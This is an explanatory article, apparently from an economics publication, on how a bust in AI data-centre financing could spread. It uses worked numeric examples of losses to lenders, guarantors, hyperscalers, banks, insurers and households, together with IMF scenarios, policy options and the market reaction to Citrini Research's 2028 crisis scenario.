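| Model labs | Lose customers | Keep customers but lose margins | Fail if they depend on investors |
| Users | Gain little | Gain the most | May pay more for scarce computing |

One kind of bust can also lead to another. Chicago Booth's *How Worried Should We Be About AI Debt?* reports that in July 2026 a Chinese laboratory released a free model that nearly matched the leading American ones. If such releases pushed prices down far enough, lenders might stop funding new data centres even as AI use grew.

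### Who pays first?

Suppose a special purpose vehicle builds a data centre for $10 billion. Its owners put in $1 billion of equity, junior lenders $2 billion and senior lenders $7 billion. If the tenant later leaves and the vehicle has to sell the data centre, the proceeds go to the senior lenders until they have recovered their $7 billion, then to the junior lenders, and then to the owners.

In the last two columns of the table, another company has given a residual value guarantee of $9 billion, enough to repay all the debt.

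| Loss | Value falls 25%, no guarantee | Value falls 50%, no guarantee | Value falls 25%, guarantee | Value falls 50%, guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owners | $1bn | $1bn | $1bn | $1bn |
| Junior lenders | $1.5bn | $2bn | $0 | $0 |
| Senior lenders | $0 | $2bn | $0 | $0 |
| Guarantor | – | – | $1.5bn | $4bn |
| Total | $2.5bn | $5bn | $2.5bn | $5bn |

The owners lose everything whether the value falls by 25% or 50%, with or without a guarantee. Without a guarantee, a 25% fall costs the junior lenders three-quarters of their money, while the senior lenders lose nothing. A 50% fall wipes out the junior lenders and costs the senior lenders 29% of what they lent. With the guarantee, both groups of lenders get all their money back, but the total loss is the same because the guarantor pays instead.

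Real guarantees often cover less. If the guarantor's payment were capped at $3 billion, the junior lenders would lose $1 billion after a 50% fall. If the guarantee covered only the senior debt, as Broadcom's does in the Anthropic deal, the guarantor would pay $2 billion and the junior lenders would lose everything. If a guarantor can't pay at all, the losses go back to those in the first two columns.

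The example also assumes a sale. If the tenant stays and pays the agreed rent, the lenders receive their money no matter how little the data centre would sell for. The loss then falls on the tenant's shareholders, because their company is paying more than the market rent.

Lenders have little basis for judging whether a 25% or a 50% fall is more likely. Used AI chips have no good reference price, according to SemiAnalysis, and companies mostly negotiate chip rentals in private.

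### Chip makers

Nvidia would probably lose more from a fall in orders than from its guarantees. Data centres provided 93% of its revenue in the latest quarter. If those sales halved, Nvidia would each quarter lose about $54 billion of revenue and, at its current gross margin, about $40 billion of profit. Within nine months the lost profit would exceed the maximum cost of its guarantees.

That maximum was $118 billion in November, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Nvidia pays only if its partners default. About $105 billion of the total relates to a campus in Ohio, where OpenAI is due to rent space under 20-year leases. The Energy Mag's *NVIDIA Discloses $105 Billion Liability Cap* describes this as a residual value guarantee covering the data centre and its power and transmission equipment. If OpenAI defaulted and the assets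 sold for 60% of a $105 billion guaranteed value, Nvidia would owe $42 billion. It would owe the full $105 billion only if the assets were worthless.

*Nvidia Has Put $198 Billion Behind the AI Data-Center Boom* (Faisal, 2026) reports a higher figure from the research firm BloombergNEF, which counted at least $198 billion of credit support for data-centre developers. BloombergNEF apparently includes more kinds of support than Nvidia does in its guarantee total.

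Nvidia's Ohio loan guarantee takes effect only once financing, land, power and the purchase of computing equipment are under way, according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia spells out when its data-center loan guarantees apply* (2026). If funding runs out and the project stalls before then, Nvidia owes nothing, and whoever has already spent money on the project takes the loss.

Nvidia would still have to honour its orders from suppliers. Its commitments to suppliers and customers total $540 billion (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). The supplier orders would protect chip and memory manufacturers for a while, at the expense of Nvidia's shareholders. Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in August that AI labs would provide about a quarter of its business next year, and that other customers could use the systems if a partner changed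 its plans (Fortune, 2026). Redirecting systems this way would help if one lab failed, but much less if most customers were cutting back at the same time.

### Hyperscalers and neoclouds

Hyperscalers would have to write down their data centres, which means lowering the recorded value and reporting the difference as a loss. A write-down uses no cash, because the company has already paid for the asset. Cancelling future projects can even leave a company with more cash than it had during the boom.

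The economist Jason Furman (2026) reports in *Nervous Lenders Are Safe Lenders* that the five biggest spenders used 95% of the cash from their businesses for capital expenditure over the past four quarters, compared with about half in 2024. Suppose a company takes in $100 billion and invests $95 billion. If its income drops to $80 billion in a bust and it cuts investment to $40 billion, its free cash flow rises from $5 billion to $40 billion, although its shareholders have lost much of the value of what it built. Long contracts would slow this recovery in cash flow.

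Hyperscalers could also pass some of the loss to landlords. Van Nieuwerburgh expects that if they needed less computing, they might move work out of leased data centres into their own. The owners of leased sites could therefore lose tenants even if total demand fell only a little. Lenders to separate projects would often rely on the same tenant. The finance professor Karl Schmedders (2026) notes in *AI's financial engineering could turn a tech bust into a credit crisis* that when S&P changed its outlook on Meta's credit rating to negative, it did the same for the vehicles that own the Hyperion and El Paso campuses.

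Neoclouds are more exposed, and investors already treat CoreWeave's debt as risky. Some of its bonds pay 9.6% interest on their face value but have fallen far enough in price to yield about 15%, according to Furman. Insuring its debt against default costs about 12% a year. If lenders would recover 40% of their money after a default, that price implies roughly a 20% chance of default each year. The true chance is probably lower, because sellers of the insurance also charge for taking the risk.

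Refinancing at such rates could ruin a company even if its data centres were full. A neocloud with $10 billion of debt pays $960 million of interest a year at 9.6%, but would pay $1.5 billion at 15%. Schmedders reports that one CoreWeave loan lasts about 24 months longer than the average customer contract supporting it. Nvidia has given CoreWeave some protection by agreeing to buy up to $6.3 billion of its unsold capacity through early 2032.

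Data-centre developers have to repay at least $1 trillion within five years, according to the BloombergNEF research that Faisal describes. An interviewee in PREA's magazine is less worried about this than he was, because developers can now also finance data centres by selling bonds. But that helps only while investors want to buy the bonds.

A data centre developer that loses a lender can also lose its customer. Anthropic can withdraw from a data centre that the neocloud Nscale is developing if the project's funding misses a deadline, according to *Huang told Nscale to ‘try less sleep’* (Dina, 2026). Nscale could therefore lose the contract even if Anthropic still needed the computing capacity. Nvidia was in talks in October to guarantee billions of dollars of the project's debt.

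### Model labs

Without new money, OpenAI could spend its existing cash for a time but would then have to cut costs by about half or raise prices. Either would probably drive some users to other labs. Government support looks unlikely. When OpenAI's finance chief suggested in November 2025 that Washington might guarantee data-centre financing, the White House's AI adviser replied, "There will be no federal bailout for AI," as Goswami recounts.

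Anthropic is much better protected. It raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November, according to Global Rift's *The AI Boom Has a Payback Problem, Not a Demand Problem* (2026). That would pay for about two years of computing at the third quarter's rate, even if Anthropic had no revenue, but it is only 9% of the $895 billion the company has promised to spend.

Anthropic would keep the $81.3 billion if its share price collapsed, and the people who bought the shares would bear the loss. The shares opened 34% above the offering price. If they later fell to half the offering price, investors who bought in the offering would lose 50%, and those who bought at the open would lose 63%. Employees and early investors who had sold by then would keep their gains.

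The sale is also good evidence that funding was still available in late November. Two weeks earlier, the stock market had lost $3.2 trillion in a single day, according to the economist Lenore Palladino (2026) in *Your Retirement Savings Are Fueling the AI Bubble*. Schmedders calculates that the companies supplying the AI boom lost $4.2 trillion of market value between June and mid-November. Investors had become less willing to pay the earlier prices for AI shares, but they still put a record sum into a lab. They might be less willing to fund OpenAI, because it loses far more money.

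### Builders, power companies and towns

Construction firms have usually been paid for finished work, so they would mainly lose future projects. Power companies are more exposed because they invest years ahead of demand and recover the money slowly. American utilities were due to invest about $1.4 trillion in electricity infrastructure between 2025 and 2030, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *When it all comes crashing down*. Not all of that is for data centres.

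Suppose a utility spends $1.2 billion on lines and a substation for one data centre, and plans to recover the money evenly over 30 years. The data centre closes after five years, with $1 billion still to recover. If the regulator lets the utility charge the remainder to its 500,000 other customers, each would pay $2,000 over the next 25 years. A $700 million exit fee from the data centre would reduce that to $600. If there were no exit fee and the regulator didn't let the utility charge other customers, its shareholders would bear the loss.

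Nearly 30 American states have proposed or approved special electricity rates for large users, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists reports, and some regulators are adding exit fees. But an exit fee helps only if the company that owes it can pay, which Meta almost certainly could and a bankrupt neocloud might not.

States and towns can also lose what they spent to attract a data centre. Van Nieuwerburgh notes that many states exempt the equipment from sales tax. If the site closes early, the government may never get the jobs and other taxes it expected in return for the revenue it gave up.

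### Who would gain?

If computing prices collapse, users gain immediately. But if AI stalls, cheap computing is worth less because people have less use for it. Other kinds of computing could use some, but not all, of the spare capacity.

Investors with cash can buy data centres from owners who have to sell. Suppose an investor buys a newly opened data centre for half of what it cost. Under the earlier assumptions, 40% of the revenue the original owner needed covers running costs, and the other 60% covers the investment and a 10% return on it. The new owner has only half as much investment to recover, so it can charge 30% less and still earn 10%. Its customers then benefit from the low purchase price too.

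The most likely buyers in a bust are companies that already have money and know how to run data centres, so the hyperscalers could end up with an even larger share of the market. Mihir Kshirsagar, cited in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argues that cheap three-year-old chips would not help newcomers challenge the hyperscalers, because the hyperscalers could afford newer ones.

Investors who sell in time can gain too. Funds run by the bond manager Pimco put about $28 billion into debt for data centres that serve Meta and Oracle. According to Schmedders, they had sold about half of it at a profit by late October 2026, before the bonds lost value. The buyers of those bonds took the later losses.

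Other businesses might find it easier to borrow, hire electricians or buy memory chips. "We have starved everything to feed one mouth," the labour economist Ron Hetrick told the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. AI companies have borrowed so much this year that if they pulled back, lenders could have more money for others. That might take a while, because lenders who have just lost money often become cautious with everyone.

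Electricity users could gain from spare power plants, which would lower wholesale prices, but households might pay for the unused equipment through their bills. Ari Peskoe of Harvard Law School expects long-distance transmission lines to be useful in many circumstances. Other customers might need the new power plants, but much of the local equipment built for a single data centre would be unnecessary.

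#### How long would cheap computing last?

The new owner's 30% discount would last only until its chips needed replacing. With the earlier split of 60% for chips and 40% for buildings, chips account for about 46% of the cost of providing computing, running costs for 40% and buildings for 14%. After five years the owner has to buy new chips at the normal price, and its only remaining advantage, from having bought the building at a discount, is about 7%. Even a free building would give it an advantage of only 14%.

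This estimate may be too low for sites with power connections that others can't get. The law firm Bryan Cave Leighton Paisner's *Keep the “Infra” in AI Infra* (2026) argues that scarce power and ready sites can stay valuable even when the hardware has to be removed, though power connections would be less scarce in a bust. Computing might keep getting cheaper as chips improved, but that would have happened without the bust. The most durable gains would therefore come from software, trained models and what companies learned while computing was cheap.

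### What households would lose

For most households with savings, falling share prices would do much more damage than defaults on AI debt. Chicago Booth describes a stress test by Stefan Hepp in which AI-linked shares lose $10 trillion to $14 trillion, while lenders permanently lose $60 billion to $140 billion. Even with the smallest share loss and the largest credit loss, shareholders lose about 70 times as much as lenders. The test assumes a severe fall and doesn't estimate how likely one is.

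Many people own these shares through index funds, without having chosen them. An index fund buys shares in every company in a stock market index, usually in proportion to each company's market value, so most of the money goes into the biggest companies. In late 2025 the top 20 companies made up 52% of the value of the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. If those 20 fell by half and the rest by 10%, a saver with $50,000 in a fund that followed the index would lose about $15,400. Some of the 20 have little to do with AI, so this is a rough upper estimate of the loss from such a fall in AI shares.

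Pension savers' losses would depend on the type of plan. In a retirement account such as an American 401(k), the saver's balance falls with the market. A 30-year-old has decades to recover, but someone about to retire may have to sell while prices are low. If an employer has promised a fixed pension, the employer has to make up any shortfall, and the pensioner loses only if neither the employer nor an insurance scheme can pay.

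Hepp expects the permanent losses on debt to fall first on private credit funds and specialised AI lending funds. Pension plans, university endowments and insurers owned by private equity firms supply much of those funds' money. A life insurer's owners would absorb losses before its customers. Individual savers usually have little direct exposure to AI debt. One Fidelity fund, for example, held CoreWeave bonds with a face value of about $40 million, a little over 1.6% of its portfolio, according to Schmedders. If those bonds became worthless, someone with $10,000 in the fund would lose about $160.

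In late 2025 Gita Gopinath, a former chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, estimated that a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust would cost American households more than $20 trillion and foreign investors $15 trillion. Her total is larger than Hepp's because she considered a fall in the whole stock market. If the richest tenth of American households bore 90% of a $20 trillion loss, in line with their share of stock ownership, they would lose about $1.4 million each on average, and other households would lose about $17,000 each. Pension plans would again narrow the gap a little, and the very richest people greatly raise the $1.4 million average.

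The gains during the boom followed the same pattern of ownership, so a fall in share prices would partly reverse them. But as in the dot-com crash, early buyers could still be ahead while those who bought at the peak lost heavily. About 62% of Americans, including many on modest incomes, told Gallup in 2025 that they owned shares, so many people could turn out to have bought late.

People who own no shares gained nothing from rising share prices, but could still lose their jobs or pay higher electricity bills. An electrician who earns $60,000 a year and is out of work for six months loses $30,000 in wages, nearly twice the average loss of $17,000 in the example. Losses from a bust would therefore reach further down the income scale than the boom's investment gains did, though the richest households would lose far more money.

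## How far could a bust spread through banks, markets and the economy?

An AI bust could hurt people who never bought AI shares if it caused a recession or damaged financial stability, which is the financial system's ability to absorb losses and keep lending and making payments. Falling share prices would make households spend less. Cancelled data centres would leave builders and equipment makers with less work. Defaults would hurt lenders and force some investors to sell other assets. If nobody knew who held the losses, investors might stop lending even to sound companies.

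Lower household spending and less construction could cause a recession even if every bank stayed open. Defaults, forced sales and a loss of trust could turn that recession into a financial crisis.

### Falling shares and household spending

People tend to spend less when their shares fall in value. Most economists' estimates of the drop are between about 2 and 5 cents a year for each dollar lost. The table applies that range to an American economy of about $32 trillion.

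| Lasting fall in household wealth | Spending lost per year at 2 cents | Spending lost per year at 5 cents | Share of GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4tn | $80bn | $200bn | 0.3–0.6% |
| $10tn | $200bn | $500bn | 0.6–1.6% |
| $20tn | $400bn | $1,000bn | 1.3–3.1% |

Companies on the Nasdaq lost more than $4 trillion in market value in one week in November, according to Dow Jones' *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). Because prices then partly rebounded and foreigners own some of the shares, that week probably reduced American spending by much less than the first row suggests. The other two rows match the smallest share loss in Hepp's stress test and Gopinath's estimate for a crash on the scale of the dot-com bust.

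The lower end of the range is probably more realistic, because rich people own most shares and can lose money without changing how they live. If the richest tenth of households bear 90% of the loss and cut their spending by 2 cents for each dollar they lose, while everyone else cuts by 10 cents, the average cut is 2.8 cents. But the table leaves out the further fall in spending when, for example, diners stay at home, a restaurant lays off a waiter, and the waiter spends less too.

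### Cancelled construction

Aldasoro and colleagues calculated that spending on data centres and on factories for computing equipment added an average of 0.4 percentage points a year to American growth in the three years after 2022. They warned that the net effect was probably smaller, because America imports some of the equipment.

The build-out is much larger now, and economic growth would slow even if companies only stopped increasing their spending. The five biggest builders expected to raise their capital expenditure from $381 billion in 2025 to $755 billion in 2026. That increase equals about 1.2% of American GDP before subtracting imports. If they spent $755 billion again in 2027, their spending would contribute nothing to growth that year.

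If they instead cut their spending by half, and half of what they would have bought came from abroad, American output would fall by about $190 billion, or 0.6%. Foreign suppliers would lose a similar amount, and Asian exporters would be hit hardest. South Korea's exports in September were more than 80% higher than a year earlier, and Japan's were up by a fifth, according to *IMF推演AI繁荣三种结局* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网. The export boom has also hidden weak consumer spending in the region, so these economies would have little else to rely on.

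Construction would probably fall more slowly than share prices, because companies have signed long contracts and would finish many of the sites they had started.

### Defaults and forced sales

The harm from a bust can depend more on who bears the losses than on their size. The dot-com bust wiped out about $5 trillion of share value, but most banks were unharmed and the American recession of 2001 was mild. The crisis of 2008 began with much smaller losses on mortgages, which fell on banks and other firms that had borrowed heavily and had little capital.

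Suppose a bank keeps $10 of capital, the shareholders' money that absorbs losses, for every $100 of loans. If it loses $2 on those loans, it has $98 of loans and $8 of capital, which supports only $80 of loans at the same ratio. Unless it raises new capital, it has to cut its lending by $18, and the borrowers it turns away may have nothing to do with AI. A bank with plenty of spare capital can absorb the $2 loss and keep lending.

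Investors who have borrowed to buy shares can spread losses faster. Suppose a hedge fund, a lightly regulated fund for wealthy investors and institutions, has $1 billion of its own and borrows $4 billion to buy $5 billion of shares. If the shares fall by 10%, the fund loses half its own money and now owns $9 of shares for every $1 of its own. To get back to the original $5 for every $1, it has to sell $2 billion of shares and use the money to repay debt. Those sales push prices down further and may force other funds to sell.

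According to 樊, hedge funds' borrowing relative to their own money is at its highest since the Fed's data began in 2013, and a few funds do most of the borrowing. Barr warned in November that these funds might have to sell quickly after a sharp fall in prices (EconoTimes, *Fed's Barr says AI financing obligations exceed $3 trillion*, 2026).

A fund that needs cash sells what it can, which may be government bonds. The Bank of England thinks a severe fall in shares could spread to government debt in this way. It found that hedge funds reducing their borrowing had already made November's share price swings larger, but with little effect on other markets.

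### When nobody knows who holds the losses

Suppose one of ten insurers has lost so much on AI debt that it will fail, and its lenders will lose half their money. If everybody knows which one, the other nine can borrow as usual. If nobody knows, a lender to any of them faces a 10% chance of losing half its money, an expected loss of 5%. A lender that earns only 2% on such loans will stop lending to all ten.

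AI financing is vulnerable to a loss of confidence because so much of it runs through separate companies, leases and guarantees. *The Fed's first close look at the AI buildout finds $3 trillion* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports Barr's view that such opacity can make selloffs worse when investors lose confidence. The Fed puts the large companies' promises beyond their recorded debt at over $3 trillion, and these add to the opacity because outsiders can't easily tell which of them will cost money.

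With circular financing, trouble at one company can also quickly cut off money to others. Cloud companies and chip makers have invested more than $100 billion in AI labs and cloud start-ups. Barr noted that this is a small amount for the investors but essential for the companies that receive it.

Investors briefly pulled back in October. 凤凰网 reports that bonds from CoreWeave and similar companies fell in price because of worries about borrowing costs and the labs' profits, and that two Australian data-centre firms suspended plans to sell shares to the public. Investors were still providing funding a month later, when Anthropic held a record share sale.

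Something other than disappointing revenue could trigger a bust. Kristalina Georgieva, who runs the International Monetary Fund (IMF), warns that a cyberattack or an alarming incident with an advanced model could also damage confidence. *The World Can't Afford to Get AI Wrong* (Georgieva, 2026) describes a severe case in which a fall in share prices would spread through AI companies that have borrowed heavily and invested in one another. Foreign investors own many AI assets, so the losses would also spread abroad.

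### What have banks lent?

The Fed's November report puts the largest American banks' exposure to companies involved in the AI build-out at "close to $1 trillion". That total includes large technology firms, data-centre developers, special purpose vehicles, private credit vehicles and utilities, according to EconoTimes' *Federal Reserve Finds Nearly $1 Trillion in Bank AI Exposure* (2026). It is a poor measure of what banks would lose, because many of these borrowers could repay their loans even after a severe bust. Microsoft, for example, has other businesses, and most utilities have millions of ordinary customers.

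The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago's *Tail Risk for Banks Posed by Investments in Generative Artificial Intelligence* (February 2026) gives a more detailed but narrower count. It covers banks with at least $100 billion of assets. The banks' reports to regulators don't show which loans are for AI, so the researchers added up business loans to the software, energy and semiconductor industries, which supply AI or depend on it. They then compared the total with the banks' tier 1 capital, which is mainly shareholders' money.

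| Late 2025 | Borrowed so far | Including unused credit lines |
|---|---|---|
| Total at large banks | $150bn | $450bn |
| Average share of a bank's tier 1 capital | 9% | 25% |

The right-hand column matters because companies in trouble often draw their full credit lines before they default. The average large bank could lose at most 25% of its tier 1 capital on these loans, and only if every borrower defaulted and the bank recovered nothing. If all the borrowers used their full credit lines, a fifth of them defaulted and the banks recovered half of what those borrowers owed, the average bank would lose 2.5%. If half defaulted and banks recovered only 40%, it would lose 7.5%. Either loss would hurt, but a healthy bank could survive it.

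Software loans look weakest. About 26% of the money banks have promised to software companies is for borrowers rated B or below, which means a real risk of default, compared with about 13% for all business loans. Some banks are also much more exposed than average. Lending commitments to energy and semiconductor companies exceed 20% of tier 1 capital at around a third of the banks.

The study counts exposures but doesn't model a bust. Its categories are imprecise, since they include gas distributors and software companies that have little to do with AI but leave out banks' loans to private credit funds, which may have lent to data centres. The Chicago Fed considers direct property loans to data centres too small to matter much, though it lacks good data on them. The Fed's $1 trillion includes private credit and was measured later, so the difference between the two totals doesn't show that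 banks have doubled their AI lending.

### Insurers and private credit funds

Non-banks hold most of the riskier parts of data-centre debt. The Fed names high-yield bond funds, life insurers, private debt vehicles and business development companies (investment companies that lend mainly to small and medium-sized firms) as holders. It is much less clear how much each group holds.

Aldasoro and colleagues estimated in January that private credit funds had lent over $200 billion to AI-related companies, almost 8% of all their loans, and that the total could reach $300 billion to $600 billion by 2030. Only about a fifth of the funds lent to such companies, and the loans made up about 5% of the average fund's lending. If those loans lost 40% of their value, the average fund would lose about 2%, but a fund that specialised in AI could lose most of its investors' money.

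Most private credit funds keep their investors' money for four to eight years, so a rush of withdrawals can't force them to sell. Others let investors withdraw money more often, and 樊 reports that some of these have been limiting withdrawals because investors are taking out more than they put in. The limits prevent fire sales, but an investor who needs cash may then have to sell something else.

Life insurers' customers usually can't withdraw all their money at once either, but many insurers have little capital relative to their investments. Suppose an insurer has $100 of investments and owes its customers $92, leaving $8 of capital. If $5 of the investments is AI debt and that debt loses 40% of its value, the insurer loses $2, a quarter of its capital.

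Banks lend to private credit funds too. *Study shows growing bank entanglement with private credit* (Volkova, 2026) reports a Boston Fed finding that this lending has grown over the past decade but that outsiders can see little of it. Banks usually have some protection because a fund has to repay them before it repays its investors. If a fund makes $100 of loans using $40 from a bank and $60 from investors, the bank loses nothing unless the loans lose more than 60% of their value.

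### What do official scenarios predict?

The IMF has published two estimates of the damage within a year.

| IMF scenario | Assumed shock | Effect on global growth |
|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | Investors sharply lower their expectations of AI profits, and share prices fall | About 0.4 points lower |
| October 2026 | AI or its profits disappoint, share prices crash, American investment and Asian exports fall, and the dollar weakens | Up to 1.3 points lower in 2028 |

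The January figure comes from MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *IMF Sees AI Lifting Growth but Warns of Correction Risk*, and the October one from 凤凰网, which draws on the Wall Street Journal. October's estimate is three times as large, but it is for a worse event, so it doesn't mean that the IMF thinks the danger has tripled. The IMF did not say how likely the crash was.

The IMF expects the world economy to grow by 3.1% in 2026 and 3.4% in 2027 (Kurtenbach, 2026, *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year*). If growth in 2028 would otherwise be about the same as in 2027, the crash would cut it to around 2.1%, lower than in any year this century except 2009 and 2020.

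The dot-com-sized crash that Gopinath describes would cost American households and foreign investors more than $35 trillion. If they cut their spending by 2 to 5 cents for each dollar lost, they would spend $0.7 trillion to $1.75 trillion less a year. If the five biggest builders also halved their investment, the total drop in spending would be $1.1 trillion to $2.1 trillion, or 0.9–1.8% of a world economy of about $120 trillion. By this rough calculation, lower spending and construction could do as much damage as the IMF describes even if no lender failed, although a slower crash would spread the damage over several years.

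Large economic models usually represent financial trouble as a rise in borrowing costs, without tracking who owes money to whom. They therefore estimate the effects of lower spending better than the effects of fire sales or a loss of trust. If an important lender failed, the damage could exceed 1.3 points.

The IMF's April 2026 *World Economic Outlook* warned that tougher competition could also set off an abrupt fall in markets, even if AI raised productivity.

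### Could the financial system cope?

The best reason for optimism is that American banks report capital close to record levels, according to 樊. The Fed's 2026 stress test estimated that large banks would lose $708 billion in a severe recession, and that all 32 would stay above the minimum capital requirement (Wolak, 2026, *Fed annual stress test finds banks resilient in severe recession scenario*). Losing a fifth of the $1 trillion exposure would be a much smaller loss, $200 billion. The ECB also judges that a fall in the price of AI assets would not do serious direct damage to euro-area banks, though they could suffer through their links with funds and other lenders.

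Barr is less worried about direct losses for the same reason, and because debt still funds only a limited part of the boom. The big cloud companies had not yet spent or borrowed as much in total as telecommunications companies did in the boom that began in 1995. They had also borrowed little until 2026 because their cash flows were large.

In a January paper that does not necessarily reflect the views of the BIS, Aldasoro and colleagues judged the risks to the economy and to financial stability "moderate". They pointed out that AI investment was about 1% of American GDP and that most private credit funds had lent little to AI companies. But they noted that lenders charged AI companies about the same interest as other private credit borrowers, while shareholders valued AI companies as if they would earn extraordinary profits. They concluded that either lenders were underestimating the risk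 or shareholders were expecting too much.

Lenders and shareholders could both be right, since lenders only need the company to survive, while shareholders need it to do very well. But this explanation is less convincing for a neocloud with large debts than for a company that has borrowed little.

Several facts behind the January judgement have since changed. The biggest builders' capital expenditure has roughly doubled, and in the third quarter three of them spent more cash than their businesses produced. Georgieva reports that hyperscalers' share of investment-grade bond sales rose from less than 1% to 10% in two years. Hyperscalers, chip makers and data-centre operators together are now borrowing more than the British government, according to the Bank of England.

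People who work in financial markets have become more worried too. The Fed surveys them about which shocks could threaten the financial system over the next 12 to 18 months. In autumn 2025, 30% named AI, according to WICPA's *Fed survey* (2025). The share rose to 50% in spring 2026 and 87% that autumn.

The last two surveys had only 20 and 23 respondents, so the rise was from 10 people to 20. A rise that large is still unlikely to be due to chance. Respondents could name several risks, and their worries about AI included cyberattacks as well as complex financing and falling share prices, according to Reuters' *Fed’s Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* (2026). The result therefore doesn't mean that 87% expect a bust.

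The direct risk to banks therefore still seems "moderate", but the risk to the rest of the financial system is greater. Investment funds and insurers now hold more AI debt, and hedge funds have borrowed more than at any time in over a decade. A recession without a banking crisis remains the more likely result of a bust.

### What could governments and central banks do?

**Disclosure** works best before a bust, because it helps investors avoid the few companies in trouble without abandoning the rest. The Fed made a start in November with its first section on data-centre borrowing. It would help more if companies published what they had guaranteed, for whom, and the most they might have to pay. Disclosure doesn't fix bad loans, and it could lead investors to sell sooner, but that would usually be better than letting them lend for another two years first.

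Stress tests show whether banks could survive a given shock, but a test based on an ordinary recession may miss how AI losses would arrive together. A more useful test might assume that AI shares halve, several data-centre borrowers default and a large hedge fund fails in the same month. The Fed's annual test would still cover only banks, and much of the riskier debt is elsewhere. Banks did well in the 2026 test, with the smallest fall in capital since the Fed reformed it in 2020. The Fed nevertheless left their extra capital requirements unchanged while it considers altering the test, according to *Banks ace stress test, but no capital changes at stake* (Campbell, 2026). If the Fed later lowered those requirements, banks would have less protection against a bust.

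**Interest-rate cuts** would support household spending and help sound companies refinance their debts. The Fed cut its main rate from 6.5% to 1.75% during 2001, after the dot-com crash. Inflation would make similar cuts harder now. The IMF expects global inflation of 4.7% in 2026, partly because oil costs about 41% more than in 2025, and the ECB notes that major central banks have been raising rates.

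A bust would reduce inflation, since companies would buy less copper, electricity and equipment. It might also lower interest rates around the world, which the Bank of England suspects AI companies' enormous borrowing is pushing up. Central banks could therefore probably cut rates in the end, but they might wait for proof that inflation was falling. In America, that proof would take longer to appear if the dollar weakened, as in the IMF's scenario, because imports would become more expensive. Lower rates also can't bring back customers. If a neocloud with $10 billion of debt lost $2 billion a year in rental income, a cut of 2 percentage points would save it at most $200 million a year.

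**Emergency lending** by a central bank can stop a panic from destroying sound institutions. Suppose an insurer owes $90 and has bonds that will eventually pay $95 but would sell for only $80 today. A loan lets the insurer wait for the bonds to pay out and then repay the central bank. If the bonds will pay only $60, a loan just delays the failure. The two cases would be hard to tell apart in an AI bust, because nobody has a reliable price for the used chips or half-empty data centres behind the bonds.

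**A public rescue** would go further by making taxpayers cover losses, and it would encourage companies to take risks they would otherwise avoid. Suppose a project is equally likely to make $60 million or lose $100 million. It loses $20 million on average, so a sensible company turns it down. If the company expects the government to cover 80% of any loss, it will make $20 million on average and go ahead, while taxpayers lose $40 million on average.

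The White House has ruled out a federal bailout for AI. That promise is believable for a single lab or neocloud, whose customers could move elsewhere. It would be much harder to keep if a failure threatened ordinary bank deposits, pensions or payments. Investors who expect the government to break it have less reason to be careful now. A government can limit this carelessness by protecting depositors and paying unemployment benefits while letting shareholders and risky lenders take their losses. Even that costs money, and the ECB warns that many rich countries already have high debts and are paying more to borrow.

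## Could AI's success also threaten financial stability?

Lenders could also lose money if AI succeeds. Well-paid employees who lose their jobs to AI may struggle to repay what they borrowed against their salaries, and so may companies whose products AI replaces.

The best-known version of this argument is Citrini Research's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), which the investment research firm published on 22 February. It takes the form of a memo from June 2028, when American unemployment has reached 10.2% and the S&P 500 has fallen 38% from its October 2026 peak. Citrini called it "a scenario, not a prediction" and made up the news headlines in it. The crisis unfolds roughly like this:

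1. AI agents learn to do much of the work in offices, so companies cut staff. Profits and share prices rise, and companies spend part of the savings on more AI.
2. People who lose their jobs take worse ones. A product manager on $180,000 a year becomes an Uber driver on $45,000. Those who still have good jobs save more because they fear being next.
3. Consumer spending drops sharply, since the best-paid tenth of earners do more than half of it. Companies with falling sales cut costs by replacing more workers with AI.
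4. Software companies lose revenue because customers write their own programs or have fewer employees who need a licence. Companies that investors bought with borrowed money start to default.
5. The losses reach private credit funds and the life insurers that supply much of their money. Regulators tell the insurers to hold more capital just when it is hard to raise.
6. Former high earners fall behind on their mortgages. House prices drop by 11% in San Francisco, and investors begin to doubt the whole $13 trillion mortgage market. Tax receipts are 12% below forecast when the government most needs to spend.

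After ordinary overbuilding, companies stop building until demand catches up. Citrini argues that this crisis does not correct itself that way, because weak sales give companies another reason to buy AI.

### How did markets react?

On 23 February, the day after publication, the S&P 500 fell by 1% and the Dow Jones by 1.7%. WTOP's *How major US stock indexes fared Monday, 2/23/2026* (2026) attributes the drop to new tariffs as well as fears about AI. Some companies' shares fell much further, according to *Stock Market Update* and The Edge Singapore.

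| Company | Fall on 23 February | Other news at the time |
|---|---|---|
| IBM | 13.1% | Anthropic said its coding tool could modernise COBOL, an old programming language used mainly on IBM computers |
| KKR | 8.9% | Blue Owl, another investment firm, was restricting withdrawals |
| Capital One | 8.8% | – |
| American Express | 7.2% | – |
| DoorDash | Over 6.5% | – |

Citrini had named all of these except IBM as losers, so it probably contributed to their falls. Bloomberg's *Wall Street Doesn't Know What to Think About AI Anymore* (2026) suggested this was the first market dip "partly caused by a self-published work of fiction."

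But investors were already selling such shares. On 12 February the S&P 500 fell by 1.6%, and the advertising software company AppLovin lost 19.7% even though its profit beat forecasts, according to Fortune's *AI displacement trade rocks stocks again* (2026). The damage was also limited, as seven of the index's 11 sectors rose over February as a whole, according to S&P Global (2026). The episode is good evidence that investors were nervous, but it does little to show that Citrini was right.

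### If output rises, who gets the income?

Citrini gives the example of a company that used to spend $100 million on employees and $5 million on AI, and now spends $70 million on employees and $20 million on AI. The $30 million its employees have lost has all gone to others, with $15 million going to AI suppliers and the rest to shareholders as profit or to customers as lower prices.

Citadel Securities' *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026), a reply from a trading firm, makes the same point about the whole economy. If the country produces more, consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too, because somebody buys the extra output. This is a good objection to what Citrini calls "Ghost GDP", output that appears in the national accounts but never circulates.

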